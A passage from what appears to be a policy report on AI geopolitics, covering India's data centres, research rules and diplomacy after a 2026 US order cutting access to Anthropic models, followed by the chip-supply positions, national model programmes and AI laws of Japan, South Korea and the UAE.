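| Google in Visakhapatnam, $15 billion | Under construction |
| Amazon in Mumbai and Hyderabad, $12.7 billion | Expanding existing sites |
| Government system in Delhi, 1.1 exaflops | Ordered by August 2026 |
| Reliance and Adani, about $100 billion or more each | Pledges that run for many years |

Rhodium Group counts more than $300 billion of commitments in a year. Goel reports in *India's AI data centres may deploy up to 700,000 GPUs* that the investment bank Avendus Capital found an active data centre pipeline of just over 3 gigawatts, which would cost about $25 billion over five years. Less than a third of that capacity is for AI. The two spending figures cover different periods, and the larger one may include chips as well as buildings, but a partner should still plan around the smaller one.

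Foreign companies come for cheap construction and a tax holiday that runs until 2047 for cloud providers serving customers abroad from India. Singh wants India to become the world's capital of inference, which means running finished models to answer users' requests and requires a copy of the weights in the data centre. An American developer that served Asia from Hyderabad would have to guard its weights there as carefully as at home, so it would probably keep them in a building run by Microsoft or Google rather than rent from the cheapest local bidder. The system on order in Delhi matters because the Indian government will own it and can run its own sensitive work there. It will be small, equivalent to roughly 1,100 H100s if the figure refers to the precision normally used for training.

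India has surplus electricity in some places and shortages in others. Between April and June 2026 it wasted 8,100 gigawatt-hours of solar power, 11% of its solar output, because the grid could not carry it. That averages about 3.7 gigawatts over the quarter, twice what all the country's data centres could draw. But this surplus is available only in daylight and often far from the cities, while data centres also need power at night. Industrial users also pay surcharges that subsidise other customers, so they benefit little from the fall in wholesale prices.

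Mumbai has 61 data centres, and such facilities could use a third of the city's electricity by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *India’s data centre boom is straining its power grid*. Many data centres also evaporate water for cooling, and they need most of it in the hot months, when Indian cities have the least to spare.

A typical data centre project needs 30 to 40 separate approvals, and the Lowy Institute notes that different authorities usually handle land, the environment and the grid connection. State governments have justified their incentives by promising more jobs than data centres can provide, since the centres employ few people once built. Rhodium Group considers the national tax holiday fairly secure but expects pressure on the states to revise their terms. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about state policy than national policy.

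### What limits joint research

An Indian non-profit needs the home ministry's approval to accept a foreign grant under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act. Since 2020 it has also had to receive the money at one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi, and it may not pass any of it on to another organisation. This rules out the usual arrangement in which one institute holds a grant and shares it with several partners. The ministry can also end an organisation's foreign funding, as it did with the Centre for Policy Research, one of the country's best-known think tanks, in January 2024.

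The Act generally exempts public bodies such as the IITs and does not cover ordinary payments for services. An American laboratory would therefore have little difficulty commissioning tests from IIT Madras. It would struggle much more to support a small independent group that studies AI risks, the kind most likely to criticise both the laboratory and the government.

Foreign researchers need a visa that matches their project, and officials examine applicants from China and Pakistan especially closely. If an American university sends a team of several nationalities, some members may be able to travel at once while others wait for months.

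India's rules on data are looser than many companies believe. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government restricts the destination, though the government can order the largest companies to keep certain data in India. Mint incorrectly writes that the Act requires companies to store data on identity, location and online activity in India. The Act also exempts research if nobody uses the data to make decisions about individuals. The main exception to the freedom to send data abroad is payment records, which the central bank has required companies to store in India since 2018.

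India's export controls should reassure a partner. India belongs to three of the four main international export-control groups, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers most dual-use electronics and software. The fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has not admitted India, partly because China objects, but this exclusion makes little difference to AI. Indian law also covers listed technology sent abroad by email.

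India's weakest area is testing. The government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, with a small centre that coordinates work at universities. So far the institute has mostly supported projects on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and reducing bias. The Mission's budget for safe and trusted AI is Rs 20 crore (just over $2 million) over five years, which is about what Britain's institute receives every ten days.

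India was not a founding member of the international network of testing institutes. It could help most by testing models in Indian languages through an API, which requires skilled speakers but little money or secrecy. India's testing institute should not receive an unreleased model without safeguards until it has permanent technical staff and secure rooms.

### From the Delhi summit to San Francisco

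In December 2025 the United States launched the Pax Silica group without India. Swain, in *Why India has no place in the 'Pax Silica' order*, attributed the exclusion to a lack of trust, while an opposition politician pointed to the quarrel between the two governments. Washington had raised its tariffs on Indian goods to 50% that August, with half of the tariff imposed as a penalty for India's purchases of Russian oil. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads the group, denied that the quarrel was connected to India's exclusion. He told reporters that he had started with countries that make chips, according to Hindustan Times' *US official* (2025).

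The dispute eased in early February 2026, when the two countries agreed on a trade framework. Washington dropped the oil penalty, and India said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years, including AI chips. India joined Pax Silica two weeks later. Although Helberg had said the trade and Pax Silica talks were separate, both moved forward once the tariffs came down.

India signed up at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the annual AI summits held in a developing country. The summit's declaration contained only voluntary measures, and 86 countries supported it, including the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told AFP that the American signature showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved", while the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the commitments "not completely inconsequential",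 according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

Developers also made two voluntary promises in Delhi, to publish statistics on how people use AI and to improve their models' performance in more languages. Mint's *India pitches inclusive AI roadmap to the world* quotes a warning that small Indian companies would struggle to afford publishing the statistics. Neither promise covers dangerous abilities or access for testers, the main concerns at Britain's summit in 2023.

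On 20 February, India and the United States signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". The Atlantic Council says their AI Opportunity Partnership focuses on light regulation and digital infrastructure. In Delhi, American officials also presented a scheme to include partner countries' leading AI companies in American export packages. A company such as Sarvam might gain foreign customers through the scheme, but it would become more closely tied to American suppliers.

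India did not join the September call for controls on frontier models when Norway and Finland launched it. Twenty countries and the European Commission are listed as signatories in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which stayed open to others. That same week, India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, warned that AI must not create new divides and that poorer countries' concerns must not lose priority, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’*. The call includes much the same message about access, and Kenya and South Africa signed it. India may have been more reluctant to endorse an international institution that Washington opposes, or one that might later judge Indian models.

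On 15 November India joined the United States and eight other countries in the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which calls the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure essential to economic security and supports cooperation in enforcing each country's own rules. The signatories will set up working groups, and one of the five proposed would cover AI security and resilience. The declaration contains no promise of chips or models. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* suggests judging it by whether partners get better access to hardware, minerals and energy.

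### What Indians concluded from the June order

The American order of June 2026 came at a bad moment for India. Anthropic had just brought Indian organisations into Project Glasswing, and a week earlier Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest IT company, had announced a partnership that included 50,000 licences for its staff. Das and Aryan (2026), in *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, report that banks and financial technology companies had been designing security tests around the models. One security executive told them that repairs that had begun to take hours would again take weeks. Another said the loss of Mythos 5 was a real setback, though losing Fable 5 hardly mattered.

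Some wanted India to respond by building its own frontier model. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, describes a proposal for a fund of $5 billion a year, almost five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget. Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's co-founder, said people should not confuse access with ownership. He has a commercial interest in this view, but investors seem to share it, since Sarvam was reportedly about to raise $300 million.

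Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, was just as alarmed but did not want the state to spend tens of billions on a giant model. He urged Indian organisations to use smaller open-weight models, both Indian and Chinese, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026). Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models* contrasts the calls for an Indian frontier model with the view of Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and Natarajan Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Consultancy Services, that India will gain more from applying AI than from competing to build the largest models.

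Nilekani and Chandrasekaran have the better economic case. Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* puts the cost of catching up in computing at tens of billions of dollars, and India cannot yet make full use of 45,000 chips, let alone a million. But applications built on one American model would have stopped working in June. For companies that follow Nilekani and Chandrasekaran, the cheapest protection is to take Vembu's advice as well and keep an open-weight model ready as a replacement. The best of these models are Chinese, however, which won't please India's new partners in Pax Silica.

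The government sought a larger budget for the Mission's next phase, began planning infrastructure under Indian control and obtained the June assurance of continued access. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top official, said US officials had told India that access "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). The assurance is weaker than it sounds because Krishnan called it an understanding, and it does not cover models that Washington never lets India have.

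### Hedger or aligned partner?

People who think India is hedging point first to its ties with Russia. Russia supplied 36% of India's imported weapons between 2020 and 2024, and its share of Indian crude oil imports rose from under 2% before the invasion of Ukraine to about 35% in 2024. Vladimir Putin visited New Delhi in December 2025, two months before the AI summit. India calls its policy strategic autonomy and has practised some version of it since independence. It also has reasons specific to computing for wanting autonomy. In the 1980s the US government refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted, and Indian engineers built their own.

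On this view, India signs only documents that don't commit it to anything. Some Indians recommend this approach. In Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, the investor Anirudh Suri proposes that India, France and Japan pool their resources to credibly threaten to switch technologies if Washington restricts access. President Macron seems interested in part of this. *National Security vs AI Access* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that within days of the June order, Macron spoke of deeper cooperation on AI between India and France. The danger for an American developer is that India would benefit from a partnership but stay neutral in a crisis over Taiwan, with American weights and chips on its territory.

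Despite its independent foreign policy, India has practical reasons to align with the United States. Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another on the disputed border in 2020, and India then banned TikTok and hundreds of other Chinese apps. Its factories depend on Chinese materials that Beijing can withhold. Russia's share of India's weapons imports has halved in a decade. American companies need more computing power than they can build at home, and India has space for it. Rhodium Group concludes that a country hosting foreign computing and selling foreign models through its IT companies cannot be neutral. It adds that, in return, India will expect reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and a real role in allied production.

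The second reading better explains India's conduct in 2026. India joined Pax Silica as soon as its trade dispute with Washington eased, and it signed the stronger declaration in November even though the June order had given it a good excuse to stay away. But shared interests in chips and data centres do not amount to an alliance, and nothing India has signed obliges it to side with the United States against Russia. A partner can probably rely on India when the problem is China, but should expect it to decide for itself on other issues.

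How India handles its spare chips could be an early test of this. If the new working groups ask members to stop Chinese developers from renting advanced chips, India will have to turn away paying customers while most of its subsidised chips have no customers.

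## Japan, South Korea and the other makers of chips and chip tools

The Nvidia chips in India's data centres, like those in America's, come from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory. American companies could not replace any of these suppliers within a few years. South Korea and Japan are also spending billions of dollars on their own models, with modest results so far. Both rely on the US military for defence, which limits how far they can use their position as suppliers to put pressure on the United States.

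### From silicon to AI chip

Nvidia designs its processors in California, mostly with American software, and sends the designs to the Taiwanese company TSMC. TSMC is a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. It starts with wafers, polished discs of very pure silicon about 30 centimetres across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make roughly half the world's wafers.

A machine, usually from Japan's Tokyo Electron, coats each wafer with photoresist, a liquid that reacts to light. Japanese companies also make most of the photoresist. An ASML machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with extreme ultraviolet light. Chemicals wash away part of the photoresist, and other machines etch the uncovered areas or add thin layers of metal and insulation. Many of those machines come from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. TSMC repeats the cycle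 for dozens of layers, which takes about three months.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea make it by stacking ordinary memory chips (DRAM) and connecting them with thousands of vertical wires. TSMC mounts the stacks beside the processor so that data travels only millimetres. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food manufacturer, makes almost all of the insulating film used in the base under the chip.

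The table combines revenue shares from The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

| Product | Largest suppliers | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC (Taiwan) 72.5%, Samsung (South Korea) 5.9%, SMIC (China) 5.4% | April to June |
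| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix (South Korea) 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron (US) 18% | April to June |
| All DRAM | Samsung 38%, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21%, CXMT (China) 9% | July to September |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands) 100% | Since the first machines |

The first row covers every kind of contract-made chip, so it understates TSMC's hold on AI processors, nearly all of which it makes.

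Chinese competitors threaten South Korea's position more than Taiwan's. China's three largest foundries together had 8.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter, down from about 9.7% in 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). They have built many factories for older chips, but most of the market's growth is in advanced ones. In memory, by contrast, China's CXMT nearly doubled its share in a year. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) adds that Apple has reportedly lobbied the Trump administration for permission to use CXMT's chips. CXMT sells mostly ordinary DRAM, and Counterpoint Research says its share could slip as the South Korean companies start supplying the next generation of high-bandwidth memory. South Korea's position in AI memory therefore looks safe for a few years, but perhaps not for a decade.

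### Why suppliers rarely use their leverage

In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan tried to pressure South Korea by tightening export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The factories kept running. South Korean companies found other suppliers, their government paid for local production, and Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride, one of the three chemicals, lost much of their business there. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

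South Korea would face similar problems if it withheld memory from American companies. Nvidia would be unable to ship most of its AI processors, but Samsung and SK hynix would break long-term contracts and lose their best customers, and Micron would take as many of their orders as it could fill. South Korea would also stop production of the Nvidia processors it wants for its own models.

The suppliers also depend on American technology. ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and the United States claims authority under its export law over many foreign products made with American equipment. In August 2025 the US government revoked the standing permission that let Samsung and SK hynix bring American tools into their Chinese factories. It later gave them licences for 2026 only, so both companies now depend on yearly US approval.

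The United States can also apply pressure faster. It can cut off access to a model within hours. A ban on selling new lithography machines would barely affect chip output for a year or more, because installed machines would keep working as long as engineers could service them. Withholding memory chips would still take weeks or months to have an effect. Supplier countries therefore do better to seek favours than to make threats. In October 2025 Nvidia promised more than 260,000 processors to South Korea's government and companies, and the country's importance as a supplier of memory to Nvidia probably helped.

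### Taiwan and the Netherlands

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. A blockade could stop TSMC without damaging its factories, since the island imports more than nine-tenths of its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas. The United States wants more chips made on its own soil, and in a January 2026 trade deal Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion there. TSMC spent $40.6 billion on equipment and buildings in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, which gives an idea of how expensive it would be to duplicate its factories. Taiwan's government wants to keep the newest processes on the island, partly because other countries would have less reason to defend it if TSMC could make the same chips in Arizona. Foreign developers need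 Taiwan as a supplier, but the threat of war makes it a risky place to keep model weights.

The Netherlands faces no military threat of this kind, but the United States and China both put pressure on it over exports. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and it later restricted some older models at Washington's urging. China still accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025, so each new restriction costs the company money. China can also retaliate. In October 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, and Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. European carmakers ran short of parts, and within weeks the Dutch suspended the order that had given them control. A partner can expect the Dutch government to keep the most advanced machines out of China but to bargain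 over each further restriction.

### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea's science ministry began a contest in June 2025 to build a national model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. Five teams entered, and every few months the ministry tests the models and eliminates the weakest. In the first round, it gave 40 points for benchmark results, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users' opinions, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*.

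The ministry also required teams to train their models from scratch. Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest search company, passed the technical evaluation but lost its place because it had used part of a model from China's Alibaba, as KBS World's *LG führt bei Koreas Projekt für eigenständige KI* reports. The rule makes sense if the aim is independence, but it removed one of the strongest companies from the contest. Naver declined an invitation to reapply, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026).

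The start-up Motif Technologies joined later. Its Motif 3 model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the best result at the time for any model from outside the United States and China, but the ministry eliminated Motif too in August (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif has probably since lost its lead among those models to Mistral's Large 4, although the two scores are not comparable because Artificial Analysis changed its scale in September.

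LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage remain in the competition, and the ministry plans to choose two finalists in February 2027. By then it may care more about a separate frontier model, on which it wants to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) starting in March 2027. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and the rest would buy training data. The government would take equity in return, and the companies would have to match its investment. The money depends on the 2027 budget, which parliament was due to vote on in December, and the ministry could choose a lead developer as early as February, according to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026).

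If each of the 10,000 chips did 1.5 quadrillion useful operations a second, together they could reach California's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for frontier models in about eleven weeks. But the frontier keeps advancing, and the ministry aims only to rival the best Chinese open-weight models.

Critics doubt that South Korea needs both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University said companies and public bodies would drop the national model once a better one existed, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replies that industry also needs cheaper, specialised models. That is reasonable, but the contest he inherited was supposed to find the country's most capable model. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon was harsher. He wrote that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began, and that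 "What was lacking was our strategy", according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

South Korea has enough public money for AI to absorb some mistakes. A state-led investment fund had provided AI companies with more than 8 trillion won by November and plans to provide over 10 trillion in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Public Growth Fund to invest over $7.55 bil. in key AI-related sectors* (2026). President Lee Jae-myung has also asked parliament for 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips, robots and data centres. UA.News' *Lee Jae-myung pledges 21.3 trillion won for AI* (2026) describes another fund of 162.3 trillion won, which the government would finance mainly with extra tax revenue from the chip boom. A fall in memory prices could therefore hurt both South Korea's chip exports and its AI budget.

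### South Korean law, testing and secrets

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP must also assess safety risks and report the results to the science ministry. No South Korean model had reached that level by mid-2026, though the planned frontier model could. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $22,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. The law does not cover AI used only for defence or national security, so it would hardly affect sensitive work with an ally.

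South Korea's AI safety institute opened in November 2024 at a state electronics research institute near Seoul, and the country's AI law gives it a legal basis. Six days after it opened, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law, and he was removed from office the following April. Parliament passed the AI law during the crisis, and the rival party, which took power under Lee Jae-myung, has kept both the law and the institute. Few countries have had their AI commitments tested so severely. But the institute is much smaller than Britain's and has published far less on dangerous abilities in unreleased models.

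South Korea is weaker at keeping secrets. In 2025 a Seoul court sent a former Samsung manager to prison for passing memory technology to CXMT, which is now gaining on Samsung and SK hynix. The same year SK Telecom, one of the three remaining contestants, disclosed that hackers had stolen SIM-card data on more than 20 million customers. Investigators found that malware had first entered its systems more than three and a half years earlier. South Korea prosecutes such leaks vigorously, and its defence companies handle American military secrets. A foreign developer should still demand a separate, audited site before it lets a South Korean commercial partner hold model weights.

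### Japan's bet on robots

Japan has good AI researchers and rich companies, but Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025 included none from Japan. Preferred Networks makes a language model called PLaMo and designs its own AI processors. In October it won state funding to develop new ones with the American company Tenstorrent (Preferred Networks, *PFN and Tenstorrent Selected for NEDO Project on xPU Design and Development*, 2026). Sakana AI in Tokyo has so far mostly combined or adapted other developers' models, including ones from Meta and China's DeepSeek. It planned to start work on its own model, Sawara, in November and to release a small version in early 2027 (Realtid, *Japans drag mot USA och Kina*). Sakana also signed a research contract with the defence ministry in July. Its chief executive, David Ha, says Japan cannot take access to American and Chinese models for granted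 in security work.

The largest project is Noetra, a company backed by SoftBank, Sony, NEC, Honda and forty other investors. It plans a language model by March 2027, a model that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical surroundings well enough to guide robots by fiscal 2030. 凤凰网's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), relaying a Nikkei report, says Japan chose to focus on manufacturing because catching up with American and Chinese companies in the most advanced models was becoming harder. Japan has an advantage in manufacturing because its factories hold decades of data and its companies build many of the world's industrial robots.

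Noetra will begin on rented computers. Its own site, with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, should open in June 2028, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). At the rate assumed for the South Korean chips, the site could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in four weeks, though its chips will no longer be new when it opens.

The Japanese state is paying for nearly all of the Noetra project. In fiscal 2026 it is contributing 387.3 billion yen, while the 44 investors are putting in a total of about 1 billion yen. Báo Mới's *Lý do khiến chi phí dự án AI quốc gia* reports that the project's total cost could rise by 800 billion yen to 1.8 trillion yen by fiscal 2030, because the yen has weakened and memory has become so expensive. High memory prices are also increasing the South Korean government's revenue. Because Noetra's investors have put in so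 little, they can easily lose interest, so the project depends on successive Japanese governments being willing to cover the extra cost.

### Japanese law and security clearances

Japan's AI promotion law of May 2025 imposes no fines. It sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, calls for companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets officials investigate harmful uses and offer guidance. Japanese copyright law also lets developers train on most published works without permission. Japan is among the countries with the fewest legal obstacles for a partner, but its officials have little power to demand information about a dangerous model.

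Japan's AI safety institute, founded in February 2024, is part of the state agency for information technology. It has mainly published guidance on testing models. In late 2025 it had only a few dozen staff, and the government planned to expand it. For now it is better suited to testing models in Japanese through an API than to checking whether an unreleased model could help someone build weapons.

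Until recently Japan vetted few people outside government. A law in force since May 2025 lets the state give security clearances to company employees who need classified information about infrastructure, supply chains and other economic matters. With a candidate's consent, officials check their finances, criminal record, drinking, mental health and foreign ties. Anyone who leaks the information risks up to five years in prison. An engineer at NEC could now get clearance to read a warning from an ally about AI-assisted attacks on power stations. But the law protects only information that the government holds and has classified, so an American company's model weights on a private Japanese server would still depend on contracts and trade-secret law for protection.

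The new system also has to overcome Japan's poor record of protecting secrets. In 2020 American officials discovered that Chinese military hackers had penetrated Japan's classified defence networks. In 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former employee of Tokyo Electron with stealing TSMC's newest chipmaking secrets. Clearances will help keep out untrustworthy people but do little to stop hackers.

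### Energy, people and trade with China

Japan and South Korea import more than four-fifths of their energy, much of it on ships that would have to avoid the waters around Taiwan in a war. Chatham House contrasts France's expansion of its energy supply with Japan's more cautious approach of using existing infrastructure more efficiently and changing planning rules. South Korea's chip factories also need huge amounts of electricity, so they will compete with the new data centres for power.

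Japan and South Korea have small home markets for language models. About 120 million people speak Japanese and some 50 million live in South Korea, and American models already handle both languages well. Local developers therefore have to compete on security or specialised knowledge, or sell abroad in English.

Nearly 30% of Japanese people are over 65, and South Korea has one of the lowest birth rates in the world. This means fewer young engineers each year, but it also creates demand for robots. Japan wants 10 million AI-equipped robots in 18 fields by 2040, according to Khaleej Times' *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots by 2040* (2026).

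China buys nearly a fifth of Japan's and South Korea's exports and punishes both countries over security policy. After Prime Minister Takaichi said in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, Beijing stopped buying Japanese seafood, and in January it banned dual-use exports to Japan's military. Any new restriction on selling chips or tools to China could prompt similar retaliation.

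### Does American protection make them dependable?

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) expects that if middle powers tried to build frontier AI against Washington's wishes, American pressure would extend to trade and security. He thinks Japan and South Korea are unlikely to join such an effort reliably because they need security guarantees. About 55,000 American troops are based in Japan and 28,500 in South Korea, and neither country has nuclear weapons.

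Japan and South Korea have mostly sided with the United States. South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence battery in 2016, and China retaliated by cutting off tourism and forcing the retailer Lotte out of China. A new South Korean president who had been sceptical of the battery kept it, but reassured Beijing that there would be no more. In 2023 Japan restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment soon after the United States had done so. Both governments have also committed large sums to keep good relations with Washington. In 2025 Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea $350 billion, in exchange for lower tariffs.

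But Japan and South Korea won't do everything the United States asks just because they depend on it. South Korea never matched the American controls on chipmaking tools, and its two memory companies still run large factories in China. The United States can expect both countries to protect the alliance, but it should also expect to bargain over any measure that would lose them Chinese customers. They may also become less willing to cooperate if the United States keeps demanding more in return for protection. Leicht warns that alliances can deteriorate quickly and gives Canada as the example.

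Japan and South Korea also work with other middle powers when the United States does not object. Samsung led Mistral's last funding round, Sakana AI signed the Paris Call, and Noetra plans to work with Oxford and Cambridge. A coalition without the United States could therefore hope for South Korean memory, Japanese materials and investment from both countries. It should not depend on either government to refuse a direct American request, such as one to stop supplying the coalition's data centres.

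## The United Arab Emirates: power, capital and doubts about security

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) depends on American military protection, as Japan and South Korea do, but it also has cheap energy and a lot of money to spend on AI. American companies are helping it build a data-centre campus near Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts, though Iran has named the project as a potential target. The US government lets two Emirati companies buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, but that permission expires in April 2027.

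### Electricity, capital and speed

The country used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and data centres used only 3 of them, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The full campus would need about 44 terawatt-hours a year, a quarter of current national consumption, so the UAE has to build new power stations for it. One project combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries to supply one gigawatt day and night from 2027. Another is a one-gigawatt gas plant meant for data centres.

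State bodies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, so a favoured project doesn't have to queue for years as it might in France or the United States. A consultant writing in The National thinks rivals will find this coordination harder to copy than the energy supply. But companies can't yet sign contracts with renewable generators, which is a problem for developers that have promised to use clean power.

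Abu Dhabi's funds also invest heavily in American AI. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) reports that MGX, the emirate's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February. No Gulf investor owns as much as 5% of Anthropic, so these investments give Abu Dhabi returns and goodwill more than control.

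### What is running at the campus

| Announced | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A 5-gigawatt campus on one site | Officials are considering several smaller sites |
| Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt | Under construction |
| The first 200 megawatts, due in 2026 | Reportedly almost finished in October |
| Up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for G42 | First chips delivered by May, number not public |

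G42, the Emirati AI company leading the project, is building Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In August an executive at Khazna, the local company building the data centres, said that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed and that workers were installing equipment inside (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). In October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first phase as almost finished, but late that month The National wrote that its progress was unclear. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gives the first phase as 500 megawatts, while the other accounts give 200. Together, these reports suggest that roughly 200 megawatts are close to completion, with none yet proven in service.

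Microsoft has given the best public figure for chips in use. In November 2025 it said it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE, or about 7,000 of the newer H100s, and licences for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. G42's allowance is much larger. If each GB300 did a quadrillion useful operations a second, 35,000 of them could reach California's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in about five weeks, probably using less than half of the first 200 megawatts.

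### The terms of access

In July 2026 the American export-control bureau, BIS, set the current terms for chip exports to the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. The American companies include Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, but not Anthropic. Other buyers still need a licence, though BIS promises to look favourably on applications involving MGX. No other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*.

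G42 and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to stay on the list. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). The rule doesn't specify whether registering in an American state would be enough or whether an American company would have to buy a majority stake. Selling a majority stake would leave Abu Dhabi without the national AI company it has spent years building, so Abu Dhabi will probably seek a renewal instead, and Washington could then attach new conditions.

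American companies are meant to run much of the campus. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate Stargate UAE once G42 has built it. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The July rule doesn't set such a split, so outsiders can't tell how much of the campus will serve Emirati customers.

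In return, the UAE must match its AI investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. Core42 is already expanding a site in New York state from 18 to 60 megawatts. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade.

Some of the money has gone to the president's family. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trumps' cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. MGX used the business's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify about the July rule and its risks to national security. The UAE also helped the United States in the war against Iran, so the deals don't prove that it got access to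 the chips because of these payments. But a later administration could cite the deals as a reason to reopen the terms.

### Emirati models and foreign researchers

The UAE made a promising start with its own models. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 40B, which briefly led a widely used ranking of open-weight models. Falcon 180B followed in September. It had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, less than 4% of California's threshold. The institute has since concentrated on smaller models.

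*Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) names two other successes: Core42's Arabic model Jais, and K2 Think from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The first K2 Think adapted a model from China's Alibaba, and Naver lost its place in South Korea's national contest for the same kind of borrowing. The university has since trained its own base model. Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025 included none from the UAE, so the country has secured far more computing power than its researchers have yet shown they can use.

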